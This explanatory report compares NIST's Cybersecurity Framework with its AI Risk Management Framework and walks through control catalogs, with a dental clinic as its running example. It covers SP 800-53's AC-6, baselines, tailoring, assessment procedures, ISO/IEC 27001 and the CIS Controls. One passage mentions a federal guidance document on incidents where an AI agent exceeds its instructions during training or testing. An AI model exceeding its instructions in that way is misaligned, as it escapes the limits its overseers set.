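# The control catalogs beneath NIST's cybersecurity framework, and what AI has in their place

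## Outcomes, controls and the links between them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and standards, publishes two voluntary frameworks for managing risks from technology. The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), first published in 2014 and updated to version 2.0 in February 2024, covers the security of computers, networks and data. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published as version 1.0 in January 2023, covers the harm that AI systems can do to people, organisations and society. Both consist mainly of results to achieve, and organisations choose how to achieve them.

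In cybersecurity, an organisation does not have to invent its own safeguards to achieve the CSF's outcomes. Standards bodies had spent years writing detailed lists of safeguards before the CSF existed, including NIST's own Special Publication (SP) 800-53, and published tables now link the CSF's outcomes to the safeguards on those lists. The AI RMF has no comparably authoritative, detailed and testable list beneath it. How much this matters for AI depends on what such a list contributes.

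### The terms, with backups as the example

A dental practice that keeps its patients' records on a computer will lose its X-rays, treatment notes and appointment book if the disk fails or a criminal encrypts it for ransom. The CSF covers this in item PR.DS-11: "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested." This is an *outcome*, a result an organisation should achieve, stated without saying how. It doesn't specify who makes the backups, how often, or with what equipment. A practice that copies its files to a memory stick every Friday could claim to meet it, and so could a bank that copies every transaction to two distant data centres.

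A *control* is a specific, checkable safeguard that an organisation puts in place. An example is "Copy the patient records every night to an encrypted drive in another building, and restore a sample of files from it every month." A *control catalog* is a numbered, maintained list of controls that organisations select from. SP 800-53 is one, and its control CP-9 covers system backups.

A dental practice has neither the need nor the staff for every control in a catalog. It can start from a *baseline*, a preselected set of controls for systems at a given level of risk. Its baseline might be small and include nightly backups. A hospital whose intensive care unit depends on its records would start from a larger one, perhaps with a second site that can take over within the hour. An *overlay* is a set of additions, removals and adjustments that fits a catalog's controls to one technology or use,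 such as networked X-ray machines.

An *assessment procedure* is a set of written steps for checking whether a control is in place and works as intended. For the nightly backup, an assessor might read the past month's log, ask the receptionist who looks after the drive, and restore ten files picked at random. Two assessors who follow the same steps should usually reach the same conclusion.

An *informative reference* is a published link from an element of one document to an element of another, for example from outcome PR.DS-11 to control CP-9. A *crosswalk* is a table of such links between two whole documents. Linked elements are not necessarily equivalent. NIST (2024) explains in CSF 2.0 that one SP 800-53 control may be one of many references needed to achieve a single outcome, while a requirement in a broad policy may partially address many outcomes. So a dentist who puts CP-9 in place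 has made progress on PR.DS-11 but may not have fully achieved it.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST calls the CSF's list of outcomes the Core. Its six functions are divided into 22 categories, and those into 106 subcategories, which are the items specific enough to work with. The backup outcome's identifier, PR.DS-11, means that it is item 11 in the Data Security category (DS) of the Protect function (PR).

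| Function | What its outcomes concern | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, roles, policy, oversight, suppliers | 6 | 31 |
| Identify | Knowledge of assets, threats and weaknesses | 3 | 21 |
| Protect | Access, training, data, platforms, resilience | 5 | 22 |
| Detect | Monitoring and analysis of suspicious events | 2 | 11 |
| Respond | Management, analysis, reporting and containment of incidents | 4 | 13 |
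| Recover | Restoration of systems, and communication meanwhile | 2 | 8 |

Nearly a third of the subcategories fall under Govern and concern management more than technology. Some of the others are very terse. The full text of RS.MI-01 is "Incidents are contained", an uncontroversial goal that gives an engineer no specific steps to follow.

NIST deliberately keeps the outcomes brief and describes them as "not a checklist of actions to perform", because the right action varies with the organisation and the use. It also keeps them neutral as to sector, country and technology, and rarely revises the main document so that it stays stable. The informative references, short "implementation examples" of steps that might help, and quick-start guides for particular audiences go out of date faster, so they are kept online, where NIST and others can update them. The implementation examples are suggestions,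 and NIST states that they neither cover every action an organisation could take nor form a baseline of required actions. NIST is taking a similar approach to its general security handbook, SP 800-100. NIST (2026), announcing a draft revision of the handbook in October, described high-level summaries organised along the lines of the CSF, with pointers to other NIST publications for technical detail.

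An organisation can do a fair amount with the outcomes alone, without a catalog. NIST suggests that it first write a Current Profile, which records the outcomes it achieves now and how well, and a Target Profile of the outcomes it wants. It then compares the two and plans how to close the gaps. The dental practice might discover in an afternoon that it makes backups but has never tried to restore from them. The CSF also has four Tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, which describe how rigorously an organisation manages cybersecurity risk, and NIST recommends the CSF as a common language between executives, managers and technicians. The practice needs a catalog at the next step, when it must decide exactly what to do about its untested backups or satisfy an insurer that it has done it.

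NIST offers the CSF for voluntary use, but its text allows for governments to adopt it through policies and mandates. An organisation under such a mandate has to use it.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for the second framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, after a request for information, several drafts and a series of workshops, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still describes it as voluntary. The first part discusses risk and lists what makes an AI system trustworthy. Such a system is reliable, safe, fair and able to withstand attacks and faults, and it protects privacy. Outsiders can learn how it reaches its results, and someone is accountable for them. The second part is a Core modelled on the CSF's, with four functions, 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern covers policy and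 responsibility across the organisation. Map identifies a particular system's context and risks, Measure assesses those risks, and Manage sets priorities and acts on them.

Outcomes in the two frameworks can look almost interchangeable. Under the CSF's GV.OC-03, an organisation understands and manages its legal, regulatory and contractual requirements for cybersecurity. Under the AI RMF's GOVERN 1.1, it understands, manages and documents its legal and regulatory requirements for AI.

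The likeness weakens where an outcome concerns the behaviour of the AI system itself. An assessor can test whether a restored file opens, but whether a hiring model is fair depends on who applies, what the employer does with the score, and which measure of fairness the assessor picks. In the framework's summary, NIST gives reasons to expect such difficulty: the data behind an AI system can change over time in ways that alter how it works, the settings in which people use it are complex enough to make failures hard to detect, and its risks arise partly from human behaviour around it. The technology has also changed since 2023. In a talk titled *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives*, Schlenoff (2026), the head of NIST's AI research and standards division, called governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry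 out multi-step tasks, and said that no consensus standards for agents yet existed.

AI developers can still use the cybersecurity catalogs for part of their work, because an AI system runs on servers, stores data and has user accounts. NIST states that the CSF's outcomes apply to AI systems as they do to other technology. The catalogs help a developer protect a model from theft, but they were not designed to determine whether the model gives dangerous advice to authorized users.

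NIST's site also has crosswalks from the AI RMF to other documents, and individuals make their own. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, linked all 72 subcategories to a privately written list of AI controls, and rated 47 as directly met by a control and 25 as partly met. Saxton drafted the links with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed them the next day. A crosswalk can therefore be made very quickly, and a link in it deserves no more trust than the control it points to.

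### The pending revision and a change of name

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF remains the current version, and NIST is revising it. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, directed NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work in slides for its outside advisory committee, and a notice on the framework's web pages reads "A revised version is in progress". No public draft had appeared by early December 2026.

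The instruction is about subject matter and does not call for controls, baselines or tests, so a revision that did only this would add none of these beneath the outcomes. One of the 19 categories, GOVERN 3, deals with workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so the revision will probably change the numbered Core as well as the explanatory text. If NIST deletes or renumbers items, everyone whose documents link to them will have to check those links.

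On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order applies to new official documents and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. For now the new term has the old legal definition, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have set. In a federal title, the phrase therefore covers systems as ordinary as spam filters and does not imply a machine cleverer than people, as it usually does elsewhere.

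Recent NIST material uses the new names inconsistently. The agency's AI topic page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), has a new heading but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's main point of contact with AI companies, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting held in May, months before the order. This report uses "AI" except in official names.

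### What a catalog adds to an outcome

Set beside the bare sentence about backups, a good catalog can supply four things.

1. A specific action. The dentist learns that someone should make copies on a schedule, protect them and try restoring from them, and can turn that into a task with a name and a date against it.
2. A way to select it. A baseline, or some other rule tied to risk, shows which controls a small practice should start with and which it can leave to hospitals.
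3. A way to test it. An assessment procedure lets an outsider establish that the control is in place and works as intended. That is a narrower finding than it may sound: a backup can pass every test in a practice whose real weakness is a shared password.
4. A shared identifier that other documents can cite. An insurer's questionnaire, a supplier's contract and an auditor's report can all refer to CP-9 and mean the same text.

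A document can supply some of the four without the others, so they are useful for judging whatever AI developers and regulators offer in place of a catalog. The CSF's implementation examples describe actions but include no test. A company's published safety policy may describe an action in detail but give outsiders no way to verify it, or reason to think a smaller company should do the same.

Identifiers are the easiest of the four to overrate, since a framework of outcomes has them too. The CSF has good ones. Its Data Security outcomes are numbered 01, 02, 10 and 11, and NIST explains that the gaps mark items from version 1.1 that it moved elsewhere. Leaving those numbers unused makes an old citation less likely to point to a new, unrelated outcome. Other documents cite these numbers, including some about AI. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity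 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions during training or testing. The document cites CSF items throughout and calls them "control references", though by the definitions above they are outcomes. A developer who follows one of those citations finds a result to achieve, and has to follow a further link to a catalog such as SP 800-53 to find a safeguard that someone else can check.

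## SP 800-53: how a security control is written, chosen and tested

The CSF's outcome PR.AA-05 concerns access permissions, which determine who can see, change or delete what on an organisation's systems. To achieve it, an organisation sets out permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows two principles. Under *least privilege*, people get only the access their work requires. Under *separation of duties*, no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. The outcome is long by the CSF's standards, but it doesn't specify whose permissions to review, how often, or what to do about a program that runs with more permissions than its user has.

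In a draft guide published in March, NIST (2026) recommends a way to turn outcomes like this into something an engineer can act on. The engineer finds the outcome in the CSF's online reference tool, filters for references to SP 800-53, opens one of the controls, and reads on to the steps for assessing it. PR.AA-05 leads to several controls, including AC-2 (managing accounts), AC-3 (enforcing access rules), AC-5 (separation of duties) and AC-6 (least privilege).

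AC-6 limits what an intruder can do with a stolen password. Someone who tricks a dental receptionist into revealing a password can do anything the receptionist's account can do. If the account can only book appointments, the damage is limited. If the whole staff shares an administrator account, the intruder can copy every patient's record and wipe the backups. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* links the control to techniques in ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' methods. One is credential dumping, in which an intruder copies stored passwords out of a computer's operating system, usually with administrator rights.

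### The parts of AC-6

NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, gives every control the same parts: a statement, a discussion, a list of related controls, any enhancements, and references. In a control number such as AC-6, AC stands for the Access Control family. NIST has written the number with a leading zero since a small update in November 2023, so AC-06 and AC-6 are the same control.

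The statement is a single sentence directing organisations to employ least privilege, allowing only the authorized access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". It covers both people and processes, which are running programs such as the one that copies a clinic's files at night.

On its own, AC-6's main sentence is barely more specific than PR.AA-05. In Revision 5, published in September 2020, NIST made the control statements "more outcome-based" by removing the words that assigned responsibility to the organisation or to the information system. Outcomes and controls are therefore less distinct in practice than in their definitions, and most of what makes AC-6 checkable is outside its main sentence.

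The discussion explains how to read the statement. An organisation may need to create extra roles and accounts to achieve least privilege, and should apply the principle while developing a system as well as while running it. The list of related controls has 12 entries, including AC-5, CM-11 on user-installed software, and PM-12 on insider threats. The links run in both directions, so a reader who starts at CM-11 also finds AC-6. They are useful because the work overlaps. For example, a receptionist without administrator rights usually can't install software either.

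AC-6's ten enhancements add functions to the base control, make it more specific or make it stronger. An organisation can't adopt one without also adopting the base control. The enhancement numbers are only labels and don't indicate strength of protection or priority.

| Item | What it requires | What the organisation fills in | Security baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Only the access that tasks require | Nothing | Moderate, high |
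| AC-6(1) | Explicit authorization for access to security functions and information | Who, which functions, which information | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(2) | Ordinary accounts for ordinary work, even for administrators | Which security functions or information | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(3) | Powerful commands over a network only for compelling reasons, with a written record of why | Which commands, which reasons | High |
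| AC-6(4) | Separate processing domains, such as virtual machines, for finer control of privileges | Nothing | None |
| AC-6(5) | Administrator accounts only for particular people or roles | Which people or roles | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(6) | No privileged access for outsiders | Nothing | None |
| AC-6(7) | Regular review of privileges, and removal of unnecessary ones | How often, which roles | Moderate, high |
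| AC-6(8) | No software running with higher privileges than its user has | Which software | None |
| AC-6(9) | A log of the use of privileged functions | Nothing | Moderate, high |
| AC-6(10) | A block on ordinary users' use of privileged functions | Nothing | Moderate, high |

The items in the third column are *parameters*, which appear in the catalog as blanks in square brackets. An organisation can fill some blanks with whatever it likes, but must fill others from a list. In AC-7, which covers failed logins, the listed choices include locking the account, delaying the next attempt and alerting an administrator.

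Some organisations fill in the blanks for many others. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use, fills them in for cloud companies. FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills the blank in AC-6(2) with "all security functions" and applies AC-6(8) to any software the company hasn't explicitly documented as an exception. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025) sets values for the department's own systems and those contractors run for it. Under AC-2, for example, staff review accounts monthly on high-impact systems and quarterly on the rest. They disable unused accounts after 30 days on high-impact systems and after 90 days on moderate-impact ones.

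Once an organisation fills in a blank, the value becomes part of the control, and an assessor tests against the completed sentence. One organisation can therefore pass AC-6(7) by reviewing privileges every month and another by reviewing them every three years. NIST warns organisations that rely on someone else's control not to assume that controls with the same identifier give the same protection. An insurer told that a clinic has AC-6(7) in place still needs to ask how often the reviews happen.

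### The twenty families

AC-6 and its enhancements make up 11 of the 1,014 controls and enhancements in the catalog, by the count in FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*. The count excludes those that NIST has withdrawn.

| Family | Items | Family | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Control (AC) | 131 | Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) | 51 |
| Awareness and Training (AT) | 15 | Planning (PL) | 11 |
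| Audit and Accountability (AU) | 56 | Program Management (PM) | 37 |
| Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA) | 25 | Personnel Security (PS) | 17 |
| Configuration Management (CM) | 56 | Personal Information Processing and Transparency (PT) | 21 |
| Contingency Planning (CP) | 49 | Risk Assessment (RA) | 22 |
| Identification and Authentication (IA) | 59 | System and Services Acquisition (SA) | 108 |
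| Incident Response (IR) | 40 | System and Communications Protection (SC) | 139 |
| Maintenance (MA) | 28 | System and Information Integrity (SI) | 102 |
| Media Protection (MP) | 20 | Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) | 27 |

Four families (AC, SA, SC and SI) hold nearly half the items. The rest extend well beyond computing to locks, fire protection, staff screening and supplier contracts. NIST writes most of the controls to apply across technologies and sectors, so the same AC-6 applies to a payroll database, a weapons system and an internet-connected thermostat.

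### How an organisation chooses its controls

US law and White House policy make the catalog mandatory for federal information systems, including those that contractors run for an agency. National security systems have separate rules for selecting controls. The catalog is voluntary for everyone else.

Suppose a federal agency runs a small dental clinic. The agency first rates the clinic's records system under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199. It considers three kinds of failure: loss of confidentiality (outsiders read the records), integrity (someone alters them) and availability (staff can't open them). It rates the potential harm from each as low, moderate or high, roughly meaning limited, serious or catastrophic.

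Say the agency decides that leaked or altered health records would do serious harm, but that the clinic could work from paper for a day or two. A second standard, FIPS 200, then sets the rating of the whole system at the highest of the three:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability) = max(moderate, moderate, low) = moderate

This is the *high-water mark* rule. NIST justifies it in SP 800-53B, the companion document that contains the baselines, by arguing that the three kinds of failure depend on one another. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password to read records can usually delete them too. The rule can also require more protection than a system needs. A public weather service that must never go offline gets the high baseline's protections for secrets even if it has few secrets. The Department of Education relaxes the rule for one family of controls,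 media protection. After a risk assessment, a system can move to a lower baseline for the controls in that family that serve only confidentiality.

SP 800-53B has a security baseline for each impact level and a separate privacy baseline. *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an independent index of the catalog by myctrl.tools, lists 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline and 370 in the high baseline, so even the most sensitive ordinary federal system starts with little more than a third of the catalog. The low baseline omits AC-6, the moderate baseline includes it with six of its enhancements, and the high baseline adds a seventh.

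The clinic therefore starts with AC-6. If the agency had rated its records system low, the clinic would have started without AC-6, but still with controls on managing accounts and enforcing access rules. The Department of Education evidently considered that not enough, and in December 2022 it added AC-6 and separation of duties to its own low baseline.

NIST wrote the baselines for a typical case. Its stated assumptions are that the system has several users and a network connection, that the data stay useful for days or longer, and that the organisation has the people and money to put the controls in place. NIST concedes that small businesses, municipalities and emergency services may not have those resources. The baselines also leave out some conditions that many organisations face, such as dishonest insiders and *advanced persistent threats* (skilled attackers who stay in a network for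 a long time). An organisation that faces them probably needs controls beyond its baseline.

*Tailoring* is how an organisation adjusts a baseline to its own circumstances, and NIST describes six kinds of adjustment. The clinic can identify common controls, which someone else operates on its behalf. For example, head office might run the login system and guard the building. The clinic can also apply scoping considerations, such as setting aside the control on wireless access if it has no wireless network. It can choose a compensating control where the standard one is impractical. If its dozen staff are too few to divide duties fully, a manager from another clinic could check its logs every week.

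The clinic also sets the controls' parameters; for example, it might decide to review administrators' privileges every quarter. It can add controls beyond the baseline, such as AC-6(8) if its X-ray software tends to run with administrator rights. Finally, it describes the chosen controls in enough detail for its technicians to implement them. NIST is now writing overlays that make such adjustments for AI systems.

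Organisations can consider cost when they tailor a baseline, but they can't drop controls arbitrarily or drop any that federal law or policy requires. They must account for every control in the baseline, record the reason for each removal, and get a responsible official's approval. The CSF has no equivalent default that organisations must justify falling below, since each organisation selects the outcomes in its own Target Profile.

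### How an assessor tests a control

Another companion, SP 800-53A, contains an assessment procedure for each control and enhancement. NIST (2022) published its current revision in January 2022. Each procedure starts with an objective, split into *determination statements*, individual claims that an assessor can find true or not. It then lists evidence the assessor can choose from, grouped under three methods.

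- *Examine* means reading or inspecting. For AC-6 the assessor might look at the access policy, the list of users' privileges, the system's settings and its logs.
- *Interview* means asking the people involved, such as the manager who decides what access each job needs and the administrator who grants it.
- *Test* means making the system do something and comparing the result with what should happen. The assessor might log in as a receptionist and try to delete an X-ray.

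*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, an online copy of NIST's text, divides the evidence into documents, the hardware and software that provide protection, and activities that people carry out. Checking more than one kind matters because they can conflict. For example, a clinic's policy may forbid receptionists to delete X-rays while its software lets them.

The assessor judges each determination statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", as The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3* explains. The second phrase is deliberately broader than "failed", because it also covers cases in which the assessor couldn't get enough evidence to decide. Here are invented findings for AC-6(7) at the clinic, which has chosen to review all administrators' privileges every quarter:

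| Determination statement | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic reviews administrators' privileges every quarter to confirm that they still need them. | The assessor reads four signed reviews from the past year. The manager explains how she compares each account with its owner's duties. The accounts in the latest review match the system's own list for that date. | Satisfied |
| The clinic reassigns or removes privileges where necessary. | The April review marks a hygienist's administrator rights for removal, because she no longer manages the X-ray software. In June the assessor checks her account and finds that she still has them. | Other than satisfied |

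The clinic held its reviews on time but didn't act on one of them. A single pass or fail for the whole enhancement would not have shown which part failed. The assessor reports the problem to the agency, where a responsible official decides whether the clinic must fix it at once, can fix it by an agreed date, or can accept the risk.

Two clinics with the same finding may have undergone quite different scrutiny. Victoria Yan Pillitteri of NIST describes the procedures as customizable, so organisations can fit them to their own risk tolerance. One assessor may check three accounts while another checks all of them. A finding of "satisfied" establishes that the clinic does what its control requires, but not whether clinics with that control suffer fewer break-ins.

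### Numbered releases

The catalog has to change as attackers and technology do, but every change makes work for the agencies, auditors and software companies that cite it. As in the CSF, NIST doesn't reuse the numbers of withdrawn items. AC-13, for example, now only points to AC-2 and AU-6, which absorbed its content.

NIST also issues small releases between full revisions. More than seven years passed between Revision 4, in April 2013, and Revision 5, while Release 5.2.0 took just over a month. It followed Executive Order 14306 of June 2025, on national cybersecurity, and NIST (2025) says it is meant to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable.

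NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page the agency still updates, gives the dates of a 2025 update to the catalog. NIST published draft changes on 22 July, took comments until 5 August, posted a preview on 22 August and published the final release on 27 August. The release added one control, SA-24, on designing systems to withstand and recover from attacks. It also added two enhancements, SA-15(13) on the format of software logs and SI-2(7) on finding the root cause of flaws. NIST reworded one existing enhancement, expanded the discussion of six other items, and updated many lists of related controls.

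The same release included matching assessment procedures, so the new items could be tested from the day they appeared. Anyone can use the new items, but NIST did not change the baselines, so each agency has to decide whether to add them.

Users can download the catalog as a spreadsheet or in formats that software can read, including the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST developed. These formats make changes quicker to adopt. Texas A&M System's *Updated Security Control Standards Catalog, September 2025* (2025) announced on 3 September, one week after release 5.2.0 came out, that the university system had updated its own code-generated catalog to match. The Canadian government has also adapted a NIST assessment guide related to SP 800-53A. Its version, the Cyber Centre's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)*, is for contractors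 that handle government information.

Release 5.2.0 seems to be the latest. NIST's comment page listed nothing newer when it was last updated on 24 July 2026, and FedRAMP's reference uses a machine-readable file that NIST modified in May 2026 without changing the release number. Another release could follow quickly, because NIST (2025) said in its August 2025 announcement that it now accepts suggestions at any time and lets the public respond to proposed changes as they come up. But two weeks is a short time for a hospital or a small supplier to notice a draft, work out what it would cost, and send comments.

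### The catalog came nine years before the framework

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required federal agencies to protect their information systems and gave NIST the job of writing the standards. NIST published FIPS 199, which defines the impact levels, in February 2004. The first SP 800-53 followed in February 2005 to support the act, according to IT Law Wiki's *NIST Special Publication 800-53*. In March 2006, FIPS 200 made the SP 800-53 controls mandatory for federal agencies.

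The CSF appeared in February 2014, after a 2013 presidential order called for a framework to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. SP 800-53 was by then in its fourth revision, and the CSF listed SP 800-53's controls beside its own outcomes. The outcome on access permissions, then numbered PR.AC-4, already pointed to AC-6. The CSF could be brief because so much detail already existed in other documents.

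The 2005 catalog was unfinished and not well tested. Open Security Architecture's *AC-06 Least Privilege* reproduces an early version of AC-6 that has one sentence, a short explanation and no enhancements. The first SP 800-53A, NIST's *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems*, is dated July 2008, so for more than two years agencies had to use controls for which NIST had published test procedures only in draft.

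Most of the controls were already old in 2005, when NIST drew on the Defense Department's controls for military systems, an intelligence community directive on protecting secrets held in computers, federal auditors' manuals and an international standard. NIST still names the defense, intelligence and audit communities among its sources, and quotes a Defense Department task force's 1970 warning that "software safeguards alone are not sufficient".

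The early version of AC-6, the control on least privilege, follows the Defense Department's 1985 Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria almost word for word. The Criteria, which security engineers call the Orange Book, define least privilege as giving each user or program "the most restrictive set of privileges" needed for its authorized tasks. The early AC-6 required a system to enforce "the most restrictive set of rights/privileges or accesses" needed for specified tasks.

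Some of the 2005 controls had been in use for two decades or more, and practitioners widely agreed on them. This experience and agreement are valuable because people who had run such systems knew which safeguards were feasible and which got in the way. But they are weaker evidence than a comparison of organisations with and without a control, which NIST did not require before including a control in the catalog. The current edition describes a similar process, in which NIST revises the catalog in response to experience, new threats, new laws and public comment.

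SP 800-53 began with actions, baselines and identifiers, and the standard tests followed three years later. A catalog can evidently become useful, and even mandatory, before its tests are ready, which makes the gap beneath the AI RMF look smaller. But SP 800-53 collected safeguards that administrators had long used on systems they understood fairly well. A writer of AI controls in 2023 had far fewer of those to collect, which makes the gap look larger.

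### The charge of box-ticking

Critics have long argued that control catalogs turn security into paperwork. An organisation with hundreds of controls to document may assign its best people to write the documentation. Its managers then come to treat complete documentation as proof that the system is secure, while attackers look for weaknesses it doesn't cover.

In October 2009 John Streufert, then head of information security at the US State Department, told a Senate subcommittee that the department had spent $133 million over six years on security documentation for about 150 major systems. The documentation came to 95,000 pages, or $1,400 a page. Much of it described a system as it had stood on the day of its assessment, which took place once every three years.

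NIST rejects this way of using its catalog. The 2021 draft of the current SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, says that assessments "are not about checklists" or about producing paper to get through an audit. SP 800-53 itself warns, under the control on access policies, that merely restating the controls doesn't give an organisation a policy. These passages show what NIST intends but aren't evidence of what agencies do.

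Tailoring makes the catalog more than a checklist when it is done in good faith, because an organisation has to think about its own risks to set aside irrelevant controls, strengthen important ones and choose sensible parameters. But every removal needs a written reason and an approval, and a busy agency can avoid that paperwork by keeping controls it doesn't need. A lazy one can set the parameters to match whatever it already does. The official who approves the plan is supposed to catch this, and centrally set values like FedRAMP's leave less room for it.

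The other reply is continuous monitoring, which SP 800-53 requires under control CA-7. Instead of waiting for a periodic assessment, an organisation keeps checking whether its controls still work. The State Department built a tool that scanned its computers every few days and gave each office a letter grade. The department reported a steep fall in measured risk within a year. But the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2011 that the tool covered only the department's Windows computers, so neither the grades nor the reported fall in risk accounted for other equipment, such as routers.

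Monitoring works best for the parts of a control that software can observe. For AC-6, a scanner can detect within minutes that a receptionist's account has administrator rights, or that a hygienist still has privileges her manager marked for removal in April. Someone has to ask whether the receptionist should be able to read treatment notes, because that depends on how the clinic divides its work.

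## ISO/IEC 27001 and the CIS Controls: two other catalogs, and the evidence that controls work

SP 800-53 has never been the only catalog beneath the CSF. In the 2014 version, the outcome on access permissions referred to AC-6, to controls in the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and to an early edition of what are now the CIS Controls.

The three catalogs differ in how an organisation gets its list of controls. NIST preselects a baseline according to how much harm a failure could do. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation chooses its own controls and justifies them to an auditor. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, prioritises its safeguards with the most common attacks in mind.

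### ISO/IEC 27001 and the Statement of Applicability

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish ISO/IEC 27001, and organisations use it to earn a certificate they can show to customers. The certificate covers a *management system*, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to run its security. An auditor from an independent certification body checks that the system exists and that people use it. The standard's main clauses set out the requirements for the system, and an appendix, Annex A, lists the controls.

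Annex A of the current edition, from 2022, has 93 controls. Cybernion, a consultancy, counts 37 organisational controls, 8 about people, 14 physical and 34 technological. The 2013 edition had 114. ISO and the IEC merged many of those and added 11, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. The additions include web filtering and secure coding.

ISO/IEC 27001's controls are brief. Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls* gives the full text of A.5.3 as "Conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility shall be segregated." That is no more specific than the CSF's outcome on the same subject. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, has guidance on each control, but an organisation can earn ISO/IEC 27001 certification without following it.

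Few dental practices would seek a certificate, but a chain of forty clinics might want one to win a contract with a health insurer. Under clause 6.1.3, the chain decides how to treat each risk it has found and which controls the treatment requires. It then compares its list with Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any necessary controls. DQS, a certification body, describes Annex A as a list of possible controls that an organisation can supplement from other sources, so the chain could add AC-6 from SP 800-53.

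The chain records the result in a *Statement of Applicability*. The clause, which ISMS Owner's *Statement of Applicability* quotes, requires the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether each is in place, and the reasons for leaving out any Annex A control. Part of the chain's statement might look like this:

| Annex A control | Included? | Reason | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|
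| A.5.3 Segregation of duties | Yes | One bookkeeper could otherwise invent a supplier and pay it | Yes |
| A.8.13 Information backup | Yes | Dentists can't treat patients safely without their records | Yes |
| A.8.23 Web filtering | Yes | Staff have twice typed passwords into fake login pages | No, planned for March |
| A.8.28 Secure coding | No | The chain writes no software | Not applicable |

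ISOReady360, which sells compliance software, accepts the reason in the last row but warns that an exclusion must be based on the risk assessment, not convenience. It also distinguishes excluding a control from inheriting it from a provider. If the chain keeps its records with a cloud provider, it still depends on the locks and guards at the provider's data centre, so it shouldn't exclude those controls as irrelevant.

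A federal agency tailoring an SP 800-53 baseline starts from a default that NIST chose, whereas the chain starts from its own risk assessment. An auditor can challenge a weak reason, but two similar chains could still choose quite different controls and both earn certificates. The insurer therefore learns little about any particular safeguard from the certificate. It needs the Statement of Applicability, which would show that web filtering is still only planned, and it needs to know which clinics the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, a later standard for AI, follows the same design.

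### The CIS Controls

CIS calls each of its 18 broad headings, such as Account Management, a "control". These contain 153 *safeguards*, which are closer to what NIST calls controls. Many are specific enough for a technician to follow. Under Safeguard 5.3, for example, an organisation deletes or disables any account that nobody has used for 45 days. In SP 800-53, each organisation sets that number itself.

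The current guide (CIS, 2025) has many more such numbers. It calls for operating system updates at least monthly. Laptops should lock after no more than 20 failed logins, and phones and tablets after no more than 10. Passwords should have at least 14 characters, or 8 if the account also uses *multi-factor authentication* (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. A small business can use these values without working out its own, although they aren't tailored to it.

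CIS originally numbered its controls in order of importance and told organisations to start at the top. Small organisations got stuck on the early controls and never reached later ones, such as the backups that would have helped them recover from ransomware. CIS therefore introduced three *implementation groups*, which draw safeguards from across the list. The first group has 56 safeguards, and each later group includes everything in the groups before it.

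| Group | Intended for | Safeguards | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG1 | Small and medium-sized organisations with little security expertise | 56 | Separate accounts for administrators' work (5.4) |
| IG2 | Organisations with IT staff, several departments and sensitive client data | 130 | A daily scan for devices on the network (1.3) |
| IG3 | Organisations with security specialists, where a successful attack could seriously harm the public | 153 | Access rights defined role by role and reviewed yearly (6.8) |

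Organisations choose their own group, which isn't always easy. A dental practice with no IT staff resembles an IG1 organisation, but CIS assumes that such organisations hold data of low sensitivity, mainly about employees and finances, and the practice holds medical records. It would probably do best to complete IG1 and then add a few IG2 items that its IT contractor can manage.

Unlike NIST's baselines, the CIS implementation groups reflect what an organisation can manage as well as what it could lose, which affects what a beginner does first. CIS asks even the smallest organisation to keep administrators' accounts separate from everyday ones, but NIST's nearest equivalent, AC-6(2), first appears in the moderate baseline.

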